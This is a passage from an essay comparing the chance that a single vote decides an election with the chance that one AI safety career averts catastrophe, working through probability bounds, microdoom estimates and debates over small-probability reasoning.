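Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, suggests a simple repair: admit uncertainty about the coin's bias. If the true level of support could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 5/*n*. Ord also mentions a 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, in which control of the upper house depended on a single vote. Brennan's assumptions imply that we shouldn't expect such a result within the lifetime of the universe.

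### A floor under the chance

Ord then shows that anyone who gives the underdog a real chance of winning must also give a single vote a real chance of being decisive. Suppose two candidates compete by simple majority and an even number *n* of other people vote. Let *p* be the underdog's chance of winning. The only substantive assumption is that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, so outcomes never become more likely further from the peak.

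There are *n*/2 possible results on either side of a tie. The peak can't be on both sides, so on at least one side the results never become less likely as they get closer to a tie. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average result on that side. The total probability of the results on that side is either *p*, if they are the underdog's wins, or 1 − *p*, which is no smaller. Dividing the smaller total by the number of results gives:

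chance of a tie ≥ *p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*

If the underdog has a 50% chance of winning, the lower bound is 1/*n*. At 10% it is 1/(5*n*), and at 1% it is 1/(50*n*). In a town with 10,000 other voters, those are chances of at least 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000, and the true chances may be much higher. Where voters elect representatives who then choose a leader, one can apply the bound at each stage and multiply the results, but Ord recommends a purpose-built model for the US system, where states differ in weight.

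For comparison, Ord says that the 1 in 60 million average for 2008 is about three times 1/*n*. That multiple looks slightly too high. The US National Archives' *2008 Presidential Election Results* gives Obama 69.3 million votes and McCain 59.6 million, 128.9 million in total, so 1 in 60 million is a little over twice 1/*n*. This doesn't affect the bound, which doesn't use the 2008 figure.

Barnett had independently found a similar but stronger bound. It requires only half of the single-peak assumption, that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. It also requires that when the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they come within ten percentage points of their opponent. This second assumption is cautious, since only one of the twelve upsets Barnett found in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018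 had a margin larger than ten points.

Suppose the underdog has a 10% chance of winning and there are a million other voters. The leader then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any other, so the chance of a tie is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or 1 in a million. In general the bound is 10*p*/*n*, five times Ord's. Barnett also allows for the coin flip that would settle a tie, and concludes that voting is worthwhile if the chance of a tie is at least 1/*n* and electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. On these assumptions, a vote in Brennan's $33 billion election is worth at least $134.92.

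In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, Brennan (2020) accepted the criticism and agreed that the coin model's estimates must be too low. Brennan's book had argued that there is no general duty to vote, but that people who do vote have a duty to do it well. If single votes matter more, the claim that there is no duty to vote is harder to defend. The duty to vote well is easier to defend, because a vote for the worse candidate does as much expected harm as a vote for the better one does good. If a vote for the better candidate is worth $250, the vote of someone who is only 60% sure which candidate is better has an expected value of $50, after subtracting the 40% chance of doing equal harm.

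### Two peaks

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It May Seem*, accept most of Barnett's argument but doubt the assumption about peaks. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52%, but pollsters may have missed a group of voters who are hard to reach. The result will be close to 52% if they haven't missed the group and close to 48% if they have. Both results are then more likely than an even split, so the distribution has two peaks with a dip in between. A possible terrorist attack just before the election could have the same effect, as could a religious leader who controls 4% of the vote and might change sides.

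These cases are plausible. Liron and Enoch point out that some 2016 polls included too few white voters without college degrees, and that some voters swung to Trump late. They don't claim to know how often the assumption fails, and they call for more data.

The proof doesn't cover such cases, but its conclusion often still holds. Suppose each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A tie is then two standard deviations from both peaks, and its probability is about 5.4/*n*, still well above 1/*n*. For the probability to fall below 1/*n*, the standard deviation in each scenario would have to be below about 0.7 points, which is more precise than most polls. Ord considers a related case, in which someone expects a landslide but doesn't know for whom. If the expected loser has a 5% chance in each scenario, the bound is still 1/(10*n*).

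### Recounts and foregone conclusions

A single vote can decide a large election by triggering or preventing a recount. This answers the common objection that one vote can never be decisive because a one-vote margin would lead to a recount or a lawsuit. Suppose any lead of up to 500 votes, for either side, triggers a recount, and each extra vote within that range raises a candidate's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. One vote then has only a thousandth of the effect it would have at an exact tie without recounts, but it has that effect at about a thousand margins. As long as those margins are about equally likely, the overall chance that one vote changes the winner is about the same as it would be without recounts.

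One of Gelman's readers raised a harder version of the objection, in which cheats push close results away from a tie. Gelman replied that if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, a voter's 1 in a million chance of deciding the election hardly changes. Even allowing generously for cheats who target close races, it might only fall to 0.9 in a million. Cheating can also just move the threshold for winning. If one side can invent up to 5,000 votes, the other needs a lead of more than 5,000 real votes, and a single vote can decide whether it gets there.

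The chance is negligible when the result is a foregone conclusion. Ord's bound allows for this, since it falls towards zero as the underdog's chance of winning does. In a comment on his post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman notes that a tie in California is much less likely than 1 in 20 million, even though at most about 20 million Californians vote. In the District of Columbia in 2008, a vote for a candidate whose victory was worth $500 to every American would have been worth about 30 cents. Gelman regards estimates of around 1 in a billion as speculative, because they depend on how the model treats rare surprises, but he thinks estimates of around 1 in a million are fairly solid. The latter can be checked by counting the realistic results in a close state.

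## Whether AI safety work is enough like voting

Nobody can count the possible results of AI safety work as Gelman could count the possible results of an election in a close state, but defenders of the comparison argue that a small chance of making a difference is an ordinary reason to act in both cases. An early example is *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012), by Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement. It puts a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The 2008 estimates make that range plausible. A volunteer who brought 61 extra supporters to the polls in New Mexico would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance, and a volunteer who brought one extra supporter in Colorado would have had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

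Wiblin guesses that a talented person who spent a career trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success ten or a hundred times smaller than a campaign volunteer's, with a payoff many orders of magnitude larger. He has never heard anyone reject campaigning on principle because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may doubt that a given campaign is worth joining. If expected value is a good guide for the volunteer, a critic has to explain at what point between the two cases it stops being a good guide.

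Wiblin also objects to any rule that ignores chances below a threshold. Under such a rule, one person could be required to avoid a project that a group of 100, with about 100 times the chance of success, should pursue. This is a smaller version of Kosonen's asteroid case, and one can again reply that one person can't choose for the other 99. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for work on the far future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo thinks it would be just as naive to put preventing extinction first if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

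The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that each person's low odds of making a difference can't justify everyone ignoring an important problem. The post advises readers to reconsider whenever they dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging. By that standard, AI risk shouldn't be dismissed, but one person's work on it still could be, since by most estimates its chance of mattering is below 1 in 10,000.

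A worked example from 2015 shows how a defender might estimate that contribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that people can make it safe if they work harder and start earlier. A team of five who spend their careers on the problem might improve the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then 10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03%, or 0.006% per person, which is about 1 in 17,000. The calculation doesn't use an astronomical payoff. A critic could call the inputs optimistic, but that objection is about the evidence for them, not about whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging.

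### The one-in-a-million line

Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Each precaution removes only part of an already tiny risk, but most people admire pilots for taking them. Astronomers likewise look for asteroids large enough to kill everyone, although the probability of one hitting the Earth is only about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. Lewis allows that some of these efforts may cost more than they are worth. If so, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would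 show it, without a special rule against small probabilities.

Voting is a less helpful example. The average American vote in 2008 had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election, which is well below Lewis's threshold, and so was the chance for a vote in New Mexico. Lewis acknowledges that the threshold would rule out voting to affect the result in elections with more than about ten million voters.

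Lewis answers that the size of a risk depends on how one slices it. By a rough calculation, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did it every day for sixty years would have about a 16% chance of injury, and if everyone did it, far more pedestrians would die. So Lewis revises the line to one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it".

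Under the revision, voting can still be justified, but much now depends on what counts as "reasonable". A lifetime of crossings is a natural slice because one person makes all the choices, as with seat belts, but a million voters are a less natural slice because each voter controls only one vote. The case for AI safety careers depends less on the revision, since most estimates put the chance that a whole career makes a difference above one in a million.

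### What one career might do

Three simple models from 2023 express the effect of a career in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. All three models start from a workforce of about 350 people, close to the estimate of 400 that Benjamin Hilton (2023) gave in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*

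In the linear model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people reduces the risk by ten points, and each newcomer contributes equally, averting 10 microdooms. In the logarithmic model, each doubling of the workforce reduces the risk by the same amount, and a field of 100,000 would lower it by 20 points. Later arrivals therefore add less, and person number 351 averts 49 microdooms. In the last model, the existing 350 people reduce the risk by ten points, and a tenth of them achieve nine-tenths of that reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, and the mean is 286.

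In 2026, an undergraduate choosing a career built a calculator with deliberately sceptical inputs, including a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and less than four working years before AI made the career obsolete. The result was that an AI safety career would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000, which would save 3,400 lives. With about 90 billion present and future people at stake, this implies that the career has about a 4 in 100 million chance of averting the catastrophe.

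The undergraduate later corrected the risk figure, which was supposed to come from the forecasting group Samotsvety, to the group's 2022 estimate of 25%. If the result rises in proportion, the chance becomes about 1.3 in a million. The undergraduate warned that other inputs may be wrong too, and now defends the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted by one career |
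|---|---|
| Team of five, divided equally | 60 |
| Linear model | 10 |
| Logarithmic model, 350 workers | 49 |
| Logarithmic model, 1,100 workers | 16 |
| Concentrated effects, median | 31 |
| Concentrated effects, mean | 286 |
| Sceptical calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.04 |
| Sceptical calculator, 25% risk | 1.3 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a larger workforce lowers the risk. The highest is about 7,000 times the lowest. Most fall between Condorcet's threshold, about 7 in a million, and Buffon's, 100 in a million, so two people who both discount small chances could reach opposite conclusions about the same career.

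The logarithmic model's result depends on the size of the field, which has grown. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, and with that many the next career averts 16 microdooms rather than 49. That count may be too low. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) found roughly 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count had only about a hundred people at these companies, though the two counts may define safety work differently.

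Many researchers outside dedicated safety organisations also contribute. Two of the main machine-learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, and most had no identifiable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. If the true workforce is 5,000, the logarithmic model gives about 3.5 microdooms.

A career also demands far more than a vote. Ten microdooms spread over 80,000 working hours is a 1 in 8 billion chance per hour of preventing a catastrophe, far lower than the average voter's chance of deciding an election with one trip to the polls. Some people who happily vote would not spend their working lives on a chance of 50 in a million. But people who choose this career mainly give up the good they could have done in another one, and the stakes here are larger than an election's. Ten microdooms are worth 80,000 lives in expectation, even if one counts only the eight billion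 people alive today. Saving that many through charities at $5,000 each would cost $400 million. The uncorrected sceptical figure is worth about 300 present lives, which a well-paid donor could match with $1.5 million.

### An election without polls

In an election, the threshold is half the votes. Polls show roughly how close a candidate is to it, and past elections show how wrong polls tend to be. AI safety may have a threshold too, an amount of work just enough to prevent catastrophe, but nobody knows where it is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, from the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt works out what follows from this kind of ignorance.

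Suppose a problem is solved completely once people have put in *D* units of effort, and not at all before. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of *D* might think it as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10,000 and 20,000. If people have already put in *z* units without success, and *y* is the most that the problem could plausibly need, then:

chance that the next unit solves it = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

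Suppose the field has done 15,000 researcher-years of work, the undergraduate's estimate, and might need up to a hundred times as much. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and 15,000 times 4.6 is 69,000, so the next researcher-year has a 1 in 69,000 chance of solving the problem. If the field might need up to 10,000 times as much, the chance only halves. Either figure must also be multiplied by the probability that the problem can be solved at all, as Cotton-Barratt told a reader who asked about impossible tasks.

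If a catastrophe would come at a particular time, an extra year of work matters only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short by then. So *z* should be the total effort by that deadline, just as a voter's chance of being decisive depends on all the votes cast by the close of polls. If the field will do another 15,000 researcher-years before the deadline, an extra year has a 1 in 138,000 chance of being decisive.

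A newcomer's chance of making the difference falls in proportion to 1/*z*, where *z* is the size of the field, just as a voter's falls in proportion to 1/*n* in an electorate of *n* people. This supports the comparison with voting, since the chance doesn't vanish in a large field. But the result of an election affects more people as the electorate grows, which is why Edlin and colleagues found that the value of a vote hardly changes. When the safety field grows, the number of people at stake stays at eight billion, so a newcomer's expected contribution falls.

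Ord's lower bound also doesn't apply to AI safety, because it depends on there being a limited number of possible results. The amount of effort that AI safety might need has no upper limit, and most of the probability could be on amounts far greater than the field will ever put in.

### Why dividing by the group gives an average

A lower bound for AI safety would need a different assumption, that each person who joins the field adds at least as much to the chance of success as the person before. Suppose that *E* people together have a chance *p* of averting the catastrophe. Their additions sum to *p*, so the average addition is *p*/*E*. If the assumption holds, the last person to join added at least this average, and one more person would too. With 1,100 people and a 1% chance of success, that is at least about 9 in a million.

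If returns are diminishing, the next person adds at most *p*/*E*. Under a logarithmic curve that starts from one worker, the next person adds *p*/(*E* × ln *E*). The natural logarithm of 1,100 is about 7, so 9 in a million becomes 1.3 in a million. Diminishing returns seem likely, because people tend to take up the most promising projects first, and 500 researchers probably have more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. But returns could rise for a while if the problem needs a large organisation rather than scattered individuals, or if a manager makes several junior researchers productive.

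Dividing the five-person team's 0.03% by five can misstate each member's effect. It gives the average, which is the share-of-the-total view unless the five contribute equally. If four would have done just as well, the fifth adds nothing, like Parfit's extra rescuer at the mine. If the project needs all five, each of them makes the full 0.03% difference.

The size of the field matters more. In the example, five people increase the effort at the time by 20%, which implies a field of about 25 people. If equal percentage increases have equal effects, five people who join a field of 1,100 avert about 1.5 microdooms each, rather than 60.

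### Harm, replacement and unequal talent

Safety work might also make a catastrophe more likely. Some people who worry about AI risk believe that past safety research sped up AI development by making AI products easier to sell. Some also think that their own community's ideas helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling the workforce cuts the risk by a tenth and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. The expected reduction is 8%. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, it is only 1%.

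Doubts about whether safety work helps or harms therefore weaken the case for a career in it, but they don't make that case Pascalian, just as a voter's doubts about the candidates don't make voting Pascalian. They do give newcomers a reason to work out how earlier safety work might have backfired before adding to it.

Someone who takes a job may replace another person who would have done it, which has no close parallel in voting because one person's vote doesn't take away another's. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours emphasised this argument in its early years, but its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives it less weight, partly because skilled posts often stay empty when a candidate turns them down.

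Some contributors to AI safety are easier to replace than others. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026, about twice the full-time workforce counted the year before. Someone who gets a place probably displaces a candidate who is nearly as good. Organisations have much more trouble finding research managers, security specialists and experienced heads of operations, so most of what a person achieves in one of those jobs might not have happened without them.

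Researchers' contributions also probably differ in size, whereas votes within a state count equally. In the model with concentrated effects, the mean of 286 microdooms is higher than the contribution at the 90th percentile. A newcomer with no idea where they will fall in this distribution should use the mean, because it includes the small chance of being exceptional. Someone with good evidence that they are typical should use a figure nearer the median of 31. But even the mean is only an average effect, calculated by dividing the assumed ten-point reduction by 350 people, and the model can't be used to estimate how much a 351st person would add.

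### Estimates that nobody can check

There are no past existential catastrophes from AI to count, whereas election forecasters can compare their predictions with hundreds of results and airlines can count engine failures. If no such catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether safety work was the reason. In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to a common response to this lack of evidence, which is to give an unproven claim about the future a probability of 1% or so and then argue that the enormous stakes make it important. People can invent endless claims of this kind, such as that a dictator named Carol will torture everyone for a very long time. Most of these claims must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another, so Thorstad wants substantial arguments before anyone gives one of them a probability as high as 1%.

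Chappell, whose arguments Thorstad criticises, replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat one set of starting assumptions as the default and require everyone else to prove theirs. Chappell also thinks that refusing to estimate a probability in practice means treating it as zero, and that a rough positive estimate can be better.

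Chappell is right that a missing track record doesn't justify an estimate of zero. But Thorstad's complaint applies to the estimates for careers, which multiply several guesses together. If three of the guesses behind a figure of 10 microdooms are each ten times too high, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million, below the average vote's chance of deciding the 2008 election. It would take about ten such corrections to bring the chance down to Monton's threshold.

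Donors are less likely to make a difference than researchers. Kosonen's figure of 1 in 10 billion for a $10,000 donation is about 1/170 of the average vote's chance of deciding the 2008 election. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who make the same estimate as Kosonen of what $1 billion of spending would achieve. They offer it as a reason for society to act, and say that society's chances are well above any level that would make acting fanatical.

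Donors must also judge the people who ask them for money. A reader of Wiblin's post pointed out that anyone can announce a plan to save the world, and that frauds and the self-deceived may outnumber competent researchers. The reader suggested asking for achievements in mathematics or computer science that a serious researcher would already have and an impostor would find too hard to fake. Such achievements are evidence of competence, but not of how much a donation lowers the risk.
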